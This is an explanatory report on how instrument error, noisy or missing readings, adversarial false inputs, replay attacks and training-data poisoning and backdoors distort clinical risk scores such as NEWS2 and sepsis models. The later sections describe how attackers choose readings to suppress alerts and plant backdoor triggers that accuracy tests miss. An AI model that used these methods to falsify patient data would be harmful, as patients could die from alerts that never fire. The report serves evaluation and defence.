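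*Analytical Performance Specifications for Input Variables* (Andersen, Röttger and colleagues, 2024) examined how the ordinary imprecision of laboratory instruments affects MELD, a score for the severity of liver disease. MELD uses three blood results: bilirubin, creatinine and INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots. In its original form, the formula multiplies the natural logarithm of each result by a fixed weight. A 5% error in creatinine changes the score by about half a point, and a 5% error in bilirubin by about a fifth of a point. The formula also treats any result below 1.0 as 1.0, so an error in a healthy patient's result may have no effect on the score.

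The researchers collected 6,093 consecutive MELD scores and simulated the amount of variation defined as desirable in laboratory standards. Only 0.92% of the scores changed by a point or more, but 5.5% of samples moved to a different risk category, because a score just below a boundary can cross it with a change of a fraction of a point. In an artificial dataset built to represent the worst case, 3.26% of scores changed by a point or more. The laboratory's actual variation moved fewer samples between categories than the variation simulated from the standards did.

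Andersen and colleagues concluded that this much variation was acceptable for every use of MELD. That is reassuring about well-run laboratories, but it is little evidence about a faulty or altered instrument, whose error could be larger and would push patients across the boundary in one direction.

### Ranking and calibration

A bias that lowers every patient's log-odds equally leaves AUROC unchanged, but a bias in only some monitors can reduce it. The table shows the results of the logistic model above for four invented patients.

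| Patient | Developed sepsis | Risk with correct readings | Risk if every monitor reads 3 points high | Risk if only A's monitor reads 3 points high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 18% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| B | No | 12% | 7.0% | 12% |
| C | Yes | 10% | 5.7% | 10% |
| D | No | 4% | 2.2% | 4% |
| AUROC | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Pairing each patient with sepsis in the table with each patient without it gives four pairs. With correct readings, the model ranks three pairs correctly and reverses C and B, so AUROC is 0.75. If every monitor reads 3 points high, all the log-odds fall by 0.60. The order and AUROC do not change, but the predicted risks are now far too low, and patient C no longer triggers an alert at a threshold of 8%. If only A's monitor is wrong, A drops below B and AUROC falls to 0.50.

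The four-patient example exaggerates the damage to the ranking. Suppose a large hospital has a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.80, and the log-odds follow bell curves of equal width in patients with and without sepsis. If half the monitors, chosen at random, read 3 points high, AUROC falls only to about 0.79. If the faulty monitors were instead attached to exactly the patients who would develop sepsis, it would fall to about 0.69. A hospital that watched only AUROC might therefore miss a bias in half its monitors.

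In practice, even a fault on every monitor doesn't affect all patients equally. Saturation can't exceed 100%, so a monitor that adds 3 points to other patients' readings can add at most 1 point to a true 99% without showing an impossible value. NEWS2 and tree-based models also use cut-offs, so the same error lowers some patients' scores more than others'. AUROC then changes a little, but much less than the predicted risks do.

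*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends measuring discrimination and calibration separately, because a single figure combining them is often less informative. It also notes that researchers report discrimination more often than calibration.

Biases that affect only some results are common in laboratories. Luu (2025), in *Laboratory Data as a Potential Source of Bias in Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of albumin, a blood protein. Guidelines advise blood thinners for certain kidney patients whose albumin falls below 25 grams per litre. One widely used dye method reads on average 1.5% to 13.9% higher than antibody-based methods, depending on the comparison. Researchers calculated that using the dye method could leave 21% to 59% of patients with one form of kidney disease without the treatment they should have had.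 The gap between methods ranged from 0.2 to 11 grams per litre in individual patients, so subtracting a constant would not correct it.

A risk model usually can't allow for differences between instruments or methods because, as Luu explains, health records rarely include which ones produced a result. Measurement bias can also depend on the patient. For example, pulse oximeters tend to read too high in people with darker skin.

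Models that use the change between two readings can also be wrong when the readings come from different monitors. If the same monitor takes both readings, a constant bias cancels out. But if a patient with a steady saturation of 93% moves from an accurate monitor to one that reads 3 points high, the record shows an improvement that never happened. Luu describes a simulation that combined blood glucose measurements from different sources. As the measurements became less reliable, it became harder to classify a patient's current state, and harder still to tell whether a change between two values was significant.

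### A test on a sepsis model

Yesil, Talli and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of analytical bias on machine learning models for sepsis prediction*, tested how laboratory bias affects a sepsis model. They used blood counts and a test for inflammation, the erythrocyte sedimentation rate, from 104 outpatients and 107 patients on wards for acute inflammatory illness. Their model was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups. They then changed the test results using 26 combinations of biases, all within limits that laboratory standards accept (at most 7.7% for white blood cells, 6.7% for platelets and 31.6% for the sedimentation rate).

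The model's AUROC was 0.906 with the original data. Raising the sedimentation rate by 31.6% reduced it to 0.895, and the worst combination of biases reduced it to 0.878. None of the differences was statistically significant.

This result doesn't show that accepted biases are harmless. With only 211 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the original AUROC ran from 0.806 to 0.987, so the study had little power to detect a fall of 0.03. The task was also fairly easy, since outpatients and acutely inflamed inpatients have very different blood results and few are likely to be near the boundary. A model on a ward has to separate patients who are much more alike. And because each bias applied to every patient, AUROC was a poor measure of its effect. The biases could have moved far more patients across an alert threshold than the small fall in AUROC suggests.

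### Random noise

Random measurement errors that average to zero can still bias a risk score. The patient discussed earlier has a NEWS2 total of 5 and a true saturation of 93%. If the monitor is equally likely to show 92%, 93% or 94%, its readings are correct on average. The first two readings score 2 points, but the third scores 1, so one time in three the total is 4 and nobody calls for an urgent review.

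Repeating the measurement helps with noise but not with bias. If the errors are independent, the chance that two readings in a row both show 94% is one in nine.

Noise can also cause false alerts, particularly in a model that recalculates often. Epic's model produced a score every 15 minutes in the hospitals described earlier, or 96 times a day. If new, noisy readings arrived each time, a patient whose true score was slightly below the threshold would have many chances to cross it through noise alone.

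Even a routine bedside measurement such as breathing rate can be inaccurate enough to change a risk score. To save time, staff often count breaths for 15 seconds and multiply by four, so missing or adding one breath changes the rate by four. At a true rate of 20, one extra breath turns 0 NEWS points into 2. *Respiratory Rate Measurement Using Mobile Applications in Healthcare Settings*, a 2026 review, describes a Ugandan study in which 15-second counts gave the same NEWS points as a full minute's count in only 25 of 49 cases. Counting for 30 seconds raised that to 37. A second Ugandan study found 80% agreement with the 15-second method. Only two people did the counting in each study, so neither gives a reliable figure for hospitals in general.

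### A change in how readings are taken

A model can work well with biased readings if its developers trained it on readings with the same bias. Suppose every monitor in the training hospital read 3 points high, so patients whose monitors showed 96% really had an oxygen saturation of 93%. The developers would have fitted the model's coefficients to those high readings, so the model would overestimate risk at a hospital with accurate monitors.

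Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, studied this in 432 simulated scenarios. In each one, they fitted a logistic model with one or two inputs to 2,000 artificial patients and tested it on 2,000 more, often after changing how accurately they measured the inputs. They repeated each test 10,000 times. These are average results for models with one input:

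| Measurement in use, compared with development | AUROC in development | AUROC in use | Calibration slope in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Higher by a constant | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| More random noise | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Less random noise | 0.66 | 0.75 | 3.11 |

The calibration slope, which should be 1, shows whether predictions are spread out by the right amount. If it is below 1, high predictions are too high and low ones are too low. If it is above 1, predictions are too close to the average.

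The constant shift did not change AUROC or the slope, but it raised everyone's predicted odds by about a sixth. This agrees with the four-patient example, except that in the simulation a higher reading meant a higher risk. Extra noise worsened both the ranking and the slope. In the last row, more precise measurements improved the ranking but worsened the calibration, because the model had set its weight for that input when the readings were less reliable, and that weight was now too small. A hospital that replaces old probes with better ones may therefore need to recalibrate its model.

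The directions of these effects are more useful than their sizes. About half of the simulated patients had the outcome, whereas sepsis is much rarer on most wards. The noise was also large, with a typical error of half to twice the normal spread between patients. Models with two inputs performed better when one was measured consistently. A real sepsis model has many more inputs, so a fault in one may reduce its performance less than the table suggests.

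Evidence from actual patients is consistent with this, although it can't isolate measurement as the cause. Luu describes a model trained at one institution to predict abnormal results of a hormone test. Its AUROC was 0.94 there but 0.84 and 0.74 on two outside datasets. Retraining on the outside data raised those figures to 0.89 and 0.84. Both the patients and the laboratory methods could have differed between sites. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists equipment from different manufacturers among the reasons a model may perform well in one place and badly in another, and says that calibration is especially vulnerable.

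### Missing and late readings

A missing reading can have the same effect as a wrong one. If nobody records the patient's breathing rate in the NEWS2 example and the software assumes it is normal, the total falls from 5 to 3. Some software uses the last recorded value instead. That works if the patient is stable, but if the last recorded saturation was 96% and it has since fallen to 93%, the score is again 2 points too low.

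Readings are often missing for a reason. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) calls it selective measurement when the decision to record something depends on the patient's characteristics or illness. For example, doctors tend to order a lactate test when they already suspect sepsis. A model trained on such records may give a lower risk to patients without a lactate result, which is sensible as long as a missing result means that no doctor suspected sepsis. If a broken interface has lost the result, the model may give the same lower risk to a patient whose doctor did suspect it.

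A hospital or developer can measure how filling gaps in a wearable sensor's recording affects early warning points. *Missing data imputation techniques for wireless continuous vital signs monitoring* describes removing part of a recording, filling the gap with the method being tested, and comparing the points from the original and filled recordings.

A late reading was correct when it was taken. If a patient's saturation is falling by 1 percentage point an hour, a three-hour-old reading is 3 points too high, and the logistic model gives a risk of 5.7% instead of 10%, the same error the faulty monitor caused. A delay causes the largest errors in patients who are changing fastest, whereas a biased monitor makes the same error for stable and deteriorating patients. Late readings understate the risk for patients who are getting worse and overstate it for those who are recovering.

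This error can damage the ranking of patients as well as the calibration, because its size is related to the outcome. Luijken and colleagues simulated a related case, in which the input became noisier only for patients who had the outcome. AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and the calibration slope fell to 0.55.

Delays can also affect a risk model during its development. Whittle, Royle and colleagues (2017), in *Prognosis research ideally should measure time-varying predictors at their intended moment*, point out that researchers often collect changing measurements later than a clinician would use the model. A sepsis model developed from readings taken an hour after admission may look accurate partly because the illness was easier to see by then. A hospital that runs the model when patients arrive will give it earlier, less informative readings.

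## False readings chosen to mislead a model

An attacker who can choose the false readings can start from the score they want and work back to a reading that produces it. A biased monitor, by contrast, adds the same 3 percentage points to every patient's saturation, regardless of the effect on their scores.

The ward patient from the previous section has a NEWS2 total of 5. To prevent the urgent review, an attacker needs a total of 4 or less. Any one of these changes would be enough:

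| Measurement | True reading | False reading | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 93% | 94% | 4 |
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 20 | 3 |
| Pulse per minute | 95 | 90 | 4 |

All three false readings are ordinary values for a ward patient. The attacker could change only this patient's readings, so the ward's averages would hardly move. The attacker could also make the error larger as the patient got worse.

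An evasion attack is a form of false data injection that feeds a trained model readings chosen to mislead it. A program usually picks the values. It tries many small changes, keeps those that move the score in the direction the attacker wants, and rejects any that would give readings a living patient could not have. An attacker might want to suppress a real alarm, or to cause so many false ones that staff stop trusting the system, according to *DSTAN-Med* (Hasan, Islam and Hossain, 2026).

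### What an attacker would have to know and control

The attacker must be able to change at least one of the model's inputs, and how many they can change matters. Someone who controls only the pulse oximeter cannot alter the heart's electrical trace, so the two may show different pulse rates. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins (2026), in *IoMT-SecAlarmBench*, therefore tested attackers who could alter one signal, both signals separately, or both so that they matched. A study that lets the attacker change any value in a patient's record assumes far more access, such as control of every monitor and the laboratory's results.

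An attacker benefits from making the false values believable and also from seeing the inputs that haven't been falsified. Without those inputs, the attacker can't tell how close the patient is to the alert threshold.

Studies differ most in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker can see the model's weights and calculate which change would move the score most. In a "black-box" attack, they can only submit inputs and see the resulting scores, so they search by trial and error. An attacker who can do neither must practise on a substitute and hope the real model responds in the same way. An attacker needs no substitute for NEWS2, because the Royal College of Physicians publishes its whole scoring table.

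Finally, the attacker has to keep the false readings going for as long as the model uses them, and get them past any program that screens the data. Researchers who leave out the screening underestimate how hard the attack would be, and those who include it but assume the attacker doesn't know about it overestimate how well the screening would work.

### The glucose experiment

In 2024 Elnawawy and colleagues tested false readings chosen to mislead the kind of glucose model used in the diabetes app described earlier. The attacker aimed to make the model predict high glucose when the true level was normal or low. The app would then suggest insulin the patient did not need, and taking it can be fatal.

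The commercial app's model is confidential, so the researchers used a published model instead. It was a neural network, a model with many layers of learned weights, and it predicted glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The public dataset covered six people with type 1 diabetes for eight weeks, with a reading about every five minutes. Each person had about 10,000 data points for training and 2,500 for testing. The researchers attacked seven versions of the model, one trained on each person's data and one trained on data from all six.

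The attacker could change only the readings from the glucose sensor on the body, but could also see finger-prick results, meals and insulin doses. The attacker did not know how the model worked internally. A program ranked possible false values by their effect on the prediction, which in practice would require testing them on the model or a close copy. The false values had to lie between the level above which glucose counts as high (125 mg/dL for a fasting patient, 180 mg/dL for one who had eaten two hours earlier) and 499 mg/dL, the highest reading in the data.

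Before the attack, the typical error of the predictions (the root mean square error) averaged about 18.3 mg/dL across the seven versions and was about 21 for the worst. The false readings increased the error, and more so after meals than during fasting, but the paper shows the size of the increase only in a graph. It does give success rates, meaning the share of normal or low cases in which the model wrongly predicted high glucose:

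| True glucose | When | Hardest patient to mislead | Easiest patient to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

The experiment's design explains much of the 100% success rate. Every false reading was already in the high range, and a model that receives high glucose readings now should usually predict high glucose half an hour later. The low success rates are more surprising. For one patient with low glucose after a meal, the prediction stayed out of the high range 72% of the time despite the false readings. The researchers suspect that some patients' richer histories had produced models that were harder to mislead.

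The changes were large enough that a finger-prick test would have exposed them. A patient whose true glucose level was 70 after a meal would have had a sensor reading of at least 180.

In a follow-up, *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on data from six more people in the same collection, and its success again varied widely. The model tended to be harder to mislead about people whose true readings were mostly normal. If the same were true on a ward, the model would be easiest to mislead about the sickest patients, but data from twelve people with diabetes are weak evidence for that.

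The glucose study is relevant to hospital risk scores because it shows that one false input can mislead a model even when the other inputs are true and the false value is physically possible. Its success rates don't apply to those scores, because the glucose model predicts the future value of the same measurement the attacker changed, whereas a sepsis model combines dozens of measurements to predict something else. The researchers also worked on stored data, so no patient or nurse had a chance to question a result, and they knew of no real attack on a system like this.

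### Attacks on models that use hospital records

Several years earlier, researchers had started testing models built on hospital records. In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive care data, using 6 vital signs and 13 laboratory results. The model had an AUROC of 0.91. With full access to its weights, they looked for the fewest and smallest changes to a patient's data that would reverse a correct prediction.

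Changing 3% of the entries in a patient's record, or about 27 of 912 values, made the model predict death for more than half of the patients it had correctly predicted would live. No value changed by more than 15% of that measurement's full range, and the average change was under 2%.

Changing a prediction from death to survival was harder, which is reassuring because such a change would hide a dying patient. For this change, the model was most sensitive to creatinine and sodium, which are measured in the laboratory. Oxygen saturation ranked 12th of the 19 measurements and heart rate 15th, so an attacker who controlled only a bedside monitor would have had poor options. However, Sun and colleagues wanted to show staff which measurements most needed to be right, not to imitate a realistic attacker.

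In *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems*, Newaz, Haque and colleagues (2020) altered readings from eight kinds of device, including blood pressure monitors, pulse oximeters and glucose meters. Their models sorted patients into 11 states, such as high blood pressure, abnormal oxygen level or sleep. When the aim was to cause any wrong answer, the most effective attack cut a model's accuracy by 32 percentage points, from about 90%. Attempts to cause one particular wrong answer succeeded at most 20% of the time, and two of the attack methods never succeeded when the researchers limited the changes to 10%.

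The lower figure is probably more relevant to a risk score, because an attacker who wants to suppress an alert needs one specific wrong answer. Both figures are uncertain because the researchers pooled the device data from separate public databases, and the combined records may not show how pulse, oxygen and blood pressure change together in one person.

Later studies changed diagnosis and drug codes instead of readings. In *MedAttacker*, Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021) used insurance claims to attack three types of model that predicted heart failure, kidney disease and dementia. The attacker could see only the scores and swap at most five diagnosis codes for others in the same category. An average record had about 40 visits with four or five codes each. The average success rate ranged from 11.8% for heart failure to 15.3% for dementia, and the highest rate for any one model was 26.8%. In one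 example, three swapped codes (for alcohol abuse, back pain and a chronic lung condition) lowered a patient's heart failure score from 0.70 to 0.33.

In *SurvAttack*, Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024) reported a much larger effect. They attacked four models that ranked patients by how soon they would develop acute kidney injury, and could add or remove diagnosis and drug codes as well as swap them. They measured the ranking with the concordance index, which resembles AUROC but measures how well a model predicts the order in which events happen. After they altered the records of all 3,549 test patients, one model's index fell from 0.71 to 0.08. Since 0.5 is chance, the model was putting most pairs of patients in the wrong order.

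Random changes to the codes lowered the same model's index only to 0.64, which shows how much more damage chosen errors can do than accidental ones. But the attack used the order in which patients developed kidney injury, which nobody on a ward knows in advance. The researchers suggest that an attacker could use doctors' early judgements instead, but these would sometimes be wrong, so the damage would probably be smaller.

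### Did the newer defences hold?

The defences in four studies from 2026 helped in some tests and failed in others. One approach is robust training, also called adversarial training, in which developers add altered examples with the correct answers to the training data. The model should then learn to answer correctly despite the alterations.

In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) found that models predicting death in intensive care resisted false inputs better if they had received this training. However, the test used the same simple method as the training, which changes all the inputs in one step in the direction that most increases the model's error. Attacks that take many small steps are considerably stronger, so the result doesn't show that the models would resist a determined attacker.

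Few hospitals have staff who could run such tests. Eniolade mainly asked whether AI agents could run them from written instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their audits, for a total of $12 and $8 respectively. GPT-4o, an older model, completed 11 of 18. Audits this cheap could become routine, but they would find only the weaknesses their instructions covered.

Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) point out in *ROAST* that robust training can also make a model less accurate on genuine readings. They left the models unchanged and screened the incoming data with a detector. They tested this approach with published stand-ins for sepsis, mortality and glucose models, changing one measurement in each. In the sepsis test, they set heart rate between 120 and 140 beats per minute.

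The researchers trained the detectors on data from the patients whom the attack affected least, along with altered examples. Among the more vulnerable patients, these detectors caught 71% of false readings on average, up from 65% with ordinary training. Against one attack that took many small steps, they caught 62%, compared with 65% for detectors trained on altered examples from all patients. One type of detector also raised more false alarms. Under the single-step attack, 39% of its warnings were correct, down from 60%.

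These figures may overstate how well the detectors work. The attacker did not know that a detector existed and so did not try to avoid it. In the mortality test, the false pacemaker rates were between 150 and 200 beats per minute, while the highest genuine rate in the data was 130, so a simple range check could have caught them. The paper gives the attack's success rate only for the glucose model, so it is unclear how often the false heart rates would have changed a sepsis prediction.

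Ugwuabonyi and Perkins tested bedside alarms for dangerously slow or fast heart rates and for a stopped heart. They used 627 recordings from intensive care patients, each with an electrical heart trace and a pulse trace from an oximeter. In a replay attack, they replaced part of a recording with an earlier part, so the readings were genuine but out of date.

One of the researchers' two test monitors sounded an alarm only if both signals agreed, a common way to reduce false alarms. When the researchers replayed only the pulse trace, that monitor failed to raise 38% of the rate alarms it had originally raised on recordings with a real emergency. When they replayed both traces together, it failed to raise 48%, and the detectors did no better than chance at distinguishing the replayed signals from the originals. A program trained on labelled attacks recognised them well, but it almost never identified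 a genuine emergency as one. These were simple alarms built for research, so the percentages don't apply to commercial monitors or to risk scores.

A detector can also be set up to ignore the readings an attacker is most likely to choose. Hasan and colleagues designed a detector that caught between 7.4 and 8.3 percentage points more attacks than the best earlier detector they compared it with. Its last step is a filter meant to remove false warnings. In their introduction, they say the filter cancels warnings about readings within the normal physiological range, but they also assume that attackers will stay within that range. Elsewhere they say the filter removes impossible values, and they report that it hardly reduced the number of attacks caught. A hospital would need to find out which description is right before relying on such a detector.

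### Are these attacks realistic?

The researchers arguably gave the attacker unrealistic advantages. Sun and colleagues allowed full access to the model's weights, which Ye and colleagues argue is often unrealistic because companies keep their models private. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues used knowledge of what later happened to the patients. The glucose and sepsis experiments used stand-in models, and a false reading that misleads a stand-in may have no effect on the commercial product. All the attacks were run on stored data, with no nurse at the bedside who might notice a false reading. Hasan and colleagues explain that researchers work this way because real attacks are crimes, no public dataset labels them, and staging one on live equipment could hurt someone.

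The reply is that an attacker may not need much knowledge or precision if the patient is already close to the alert threshold. Sun and colleagues found that their model needed smaller changes to reverse a prediction it was unsure of. The logistic model from the previous section shows how quickly the necessary error grows. To bring a patient's risk down to the threshold, the saturation reading must be too high by

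(log-odds of the correct risk − log-odds of the threshold) / 0.20

where 0.20 is the size of the invented coefficient for saturation. With an alert threshold of 8%, this gives:

| Correct risk | Error needed in saturation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 9% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 5.3 |
| 40% | 10.2 |

An attacker who guessed at an error of 2 points in the saturation reading would suppress the alert for a patient with a predicted risk of 9% or 10% without knowing the coefficient. For a patient with a predicted risk of 40% and a true saturation of 93%, suppressing the alert through saturation alone would require an impossible reading above 100%, so the attacker would need to falsify other inputs as well.

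The objection about stand-in models does not apply to NEWS2, because anyone can look up the real model. Replay attacks need no knowledge of the model. If a patient was stable in the morning, replaying those readings in the afternoon will probably keep the score low. The attacker would still need access to enough of the inputs, and a nurse who notices that the patient looks ill may check by hand.

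The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the success rates, which depend heavily on what the researchers allowed. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a small, well-placed error is possible. Such an error would delay an alert more easily than prevent one, because as a patient's risk climbs from 10% to 40%, it takes an ever larger false reading to keep the score below the threshold. Even a delay could be harmful in sepsis, where each hour without treatment is thought to raise mortality.

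## Altered records and outside datasets used for training

A false reading that delays an alert stays in the patient's record after discharge. Hospitals and vendors train risk models on patient records, as Mass General Brigham did with its version of Epic's sepsis model. The false reading may therefore become training data for a later model and affect patients who never used the faulty or tampered monitor.

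### How a lasting bias enters a retrained model

Retraining means fitting a model again to newer records. Suppose every monitor in a hospital has read oxygen saturation 3 percentage points too high for two years, and the hospital then retrains the earlier logistic model on those records. The retrained model assigns a reading of 96% the risk of a true saturation of 93%. The patient whose correct risk was 10%, but whom the old model scored at 5.7%, now gets a score of 10%.

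Retraining has corrected the model's risk score, but the monitors still give wrong readings. NEWS2 uses a fixed table, so it still gives that patient 2 points too few. If the hospital later repairs the monitors, the retrained model will overestimate risk instead. The same patient's monitor will show 93%, which the model will treat as a true 90%, giving a calculated risk of about 16.8%. At an alert threshold of 8%, staff would get alerts for patients whose correct risk was as low as 4.6%.

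A fault in only some of the monitors is harder to correct, because the record rarely shows which device took a reading. If half the monitors read 3 points too high, then among otherwise similar patients with a recorded saturation of 96%, some have a true saturation of 96% and a risk of 5.7%, and others have a true saturation of 93% and a risk of 10%. If the two groups are the same size, the model learns the average risk, about 7.9%, and none of these patients triggers an alert set at 8%. On most wards the healthier group would be larger, so the average would be even lower.

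False readings can also change the outcome that the model learns to predict. Developers label each past patient as having had sepsis or not, and some definitions of sepsis count low blood pressure as a sign of organ damage. A cuff that reads too high could therefore cause a patient who had sepsis to be labelled as not having had it. The effect can be large for hypertension, which is diagnosed from the reading itself. Real World Data Science's *Data Quality Under the Lens* (2026) cites a Canadian modelling study in which overestimating everyone's blood pressure by 10 mmHg raised the number of people classed as hypertensive by 50% to 63%. A model trained on those diagnoses would predict far too much hypertension but would appear accurate when tested against the same diagnoses.

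A missed alert might have a similar effect. If a low score means nobody investigates a patient, the patient may recover or die without a sepsis diagnosis. The record then counts as a case without sepsis, and the next model learns to give similar readings a low score. Death is a more reliable label, because hospitals record it independently of the monitor.

### Retraining after a detected shift

A hospital can automate retraining with a program that compares recent data with data from a reference period and retrains the model on the recent data if the two differ enough. This makes sense when the patients have changed, and a Toronto study covered in a later section found that it can help. It is a mistake when only the readings have changed.

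For example, a software fault might make a hospital's monitors overstate oxygen saturation from 1 March. The average recorded saturation rises, and by April the program detects and warns of a data shift. It then retrains the model on the records since 1 March and makes those weeks the new reference period. The warning stops because April's readings match March's, although nobody has checked the monitors. That warning may have been the only sign of the fault.

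If every monitor has the same fault, a model retrained on their readings will still give roughly correct scores until someone repairs the fault. False readings chosen to look healthy do more lasting damage. If the records of some deteriorating patients falsely show a steady oxygen saturation of 97%, saturation predicts sepsis less well in the training data, and the retrained model gives it less weight for every patient.

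Suppose the coefficient for saturation shrinks from −0.20 to −0.05 per percentage point. A real fall from 96% to 90% should multiply a patient's odds of sepsis by e^(1.2), or about 3.3, but the retrained model multiplies them by only e^(0.3), or about 1.35. Removing the tampered monitor would not restore the coefficient. The hospital would have to retrain the model on clean records or go back to an earlier version. These coefficients are invented, but Luijken and colleagues' simulations of noisy training data showed an effect in the same direction.

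The safer order is for a person to find the cause of a shift first and decide about retraining afterwards.

### Backdoors in risk models

An attacker who poisons training data may simply want to make the model worse, but the hospital would probably notice that when it tested the model. A backdoor is harder to notice. In a model, it is a trained-in response to a chosen pattern, called the trigger, with normal behaviour otherwise. (The backdoor that CISA described in the Contec monitor was a way into the device, not a trained response.)

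To create a backdoor, an attacker adds the trigger to some training records and labels them all with the same outcome, such as survival. The trigger then predicts survival almost perfectly in the training data, so the model gives it a strong weight. Later, a dying patient whose readings contain the trigger gets a low risk score, while other patients get the scores they should.

Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, tested backdoor attacks on models that predict death in intensive care. They used 21,139 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records, with 17 measurements for each of the first 48 hours. The measurements included temperature, weight and oxygen saturation, and about 57% of the values were missing. They trained logistic regression, a simple neural network, and an LSTM,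 which is a neural network designed for sequences.

The trigger was a set of small changes spread across all 17 measurements and all 48 hours. The changes followed the way each measurement normally varies, so blood pressure could rise and fall while a patient's height stayed almost constant, and missing values stayed missing. The strongest trigger scored 2 on a scale that compares a change with a measurement's normal variation, whereas random variation would average about 6.9. The researchers added the trigger to between 1% and 5% of the training records, at most about a thousand patients, and changed the outcomes in those records.

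On average, 97% of the test patients who received the trigger got the wrong prediction the attacker wanted. The LSTM was harder to mislead than the other two models, but a stronger trigger and more altered records misled it every time. The attack succeeded about equally often whether the aim was a false alarm or a missed death. The researchers did not need to know which type of model the hospital would train, since the same altered records misled all three.

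However, the attacker needs access twice. They must first change both readings and outcomes in stored records, then add the trigger across a living patient's measurements, which come from many sources. Someone who controlled a bedside monitor could change the saturation and pulse, but not the patient's weight or the coma score a nurse enters. Joe and colleagues point out that adding a fixed pattern takes so little computing that even a simple medical device could do it. That is true of the device's own readings, but they did not test a trigger confined to one device. Their claim that the trigger is hard to detect also rests mainly on how the altered records looked and on the measure of size described above, so a program built to search for triggers might find it.

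Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, put a backdoor into a model that predicts in-hospital death from clinical notes. The trigger was a short, meaningless string of letters. The model classified notes correctly without the string and gave the attacker's chosen answer when it was present. Adding a few letters to a note would be much easier than creating a pattern across 17 measurements. But this trigger could not affect a risk model that takes only numbers from devices and laboratories.

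### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

In an ordinary test, developers calculate the model's AUROC on patients it has not seen. If none of those patients has the trigger, the backdoor never operates, and the poisoned model should perform about as well as a clean one. Joe and colleagues found that, for all three types of model, the AUROC on clean data stayed more or less the same however many training records they had altered.

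A test on the poisoned dataset can be even more misleading. Developers often set aside a random part of their data for testing. If 5% of the records have the trigger and a false outcome, about 50 of every 1,000 test records will too. The backdoored model predicts the false outcome for those 50, and the test counts those predictions as correct. The backdoor may therefore slightly improve the measured accuracy.

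Testing at another hospital can reveal that a model has adapted to the quirks of one hospital's monitors, but it would probably not reveal a backdoor, because the second hospital's patients would not have the trigger either. Many developers never test at a second hospital. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis*, a 2026 review, judged 45 of 75 studies to be at high risk of bias. Common problems included testing only on data from the original source and incomplete calibration.

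### Are 100 to 500 altered records enough?

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues reviewed 41 studies in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026) and concluded that an attacker can compromise a health care AI system with as few as 100 to 500 poisoned samples, whatever the size of the dataset. For a model trained on 250,000 visits, 500 records would be 0.2% of the training data, a much smaller share than Joe and colleagues altered.

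The figure comes from laboratory experiments on other kinds of AI. The success rates below are the share of inputs containing the trigger that produced the attacker's result:

| System | Altered examples | Success rate | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 100–500 | 60–80% | Standard text datasets and simulated feedback |
| Image models | 100–500 | 65–95% | Mostly standard image collections, with some medical images |
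| Programs that learn by reward, such as schedulers | 150–300 | 65–80% | Simulations |

None of these systems uses vital signs and laboratory results to estimate the risk of sepsis or death. Most of the experiments did not use health care data, so they only weakly support a general statement about health care AI.

Abtahi and colleagues also wrote eight hypothetical attack scenarios, which they separate from documented incidents. They rated their confidence as medium for five and low for three. The two scenarios closest to a clinical risk score were both rated low. In one, an insider alters 300 to 500 old records so that a model underestimates some patients' chances of survival when ventilators are scarce. In the other, an insider biases a model that helps to allocate organs for transplant. Retraining appears in only two scenarios, one about a model that reads chest X-rays and another in which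 hundreds of fake patients give scripted histories to doctors. The researchers estimate that an attack would commonly go undetected for 6 to 12 months, but this is their judgement, since there were no cases to measure.

The claim that the size of the dataset gives no protection deserves more attention, because it could apply to risk scores too. The researchers argue that a training program usually goes through the data three to five times, so it meets 250 altered examples 750 to 1,250 times, however many clean ones surround them. For a risk model, much would depend on how rare the trigger is among genuine patients. Suppose one patient in 1,000 naturally has the pattern and 20% of those patients die. An attacker then adds 250 false records with the same pattern, all marked as survivors:

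| | 10,000 genuine records | 1 million genuine records |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine patients with the pattern | 10 | 1,000 |
| Deaths among them | 2 | 200 |
| False records added | 250 | 250 |
| Apparent risk of death with the pattern | 0.8% | 16% |

The larger dataset protects well in this example. But if no genuine patient has the pattern, the 250 false records are the only evidence about it, and a million clean records make little difference. The trigger that Joe and colleagues used covered hundreds of values, so a genuine patient would be very unlikely to match it. They found that the attack's success rose with the share of altered records, but they did not vary the size of the dataset, so their experiment doesn't show whether a larger one would protect against such a trigger.

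Abtahi and colleagues assume that the attacker is an insider with routine access to data, such as a radiology technician, a records clerk or an analyst. Building a model in-house doesn't protect against such a person. A compromised device is less useful for corrupting training data, because it can falsify readings but usually can't change whether the record shows that the patient died. But an attacker may not always need to change recorded outcomes. In some of the attacks Lyu tested on models that classify film reviews, the altered examples kept their correct labels.

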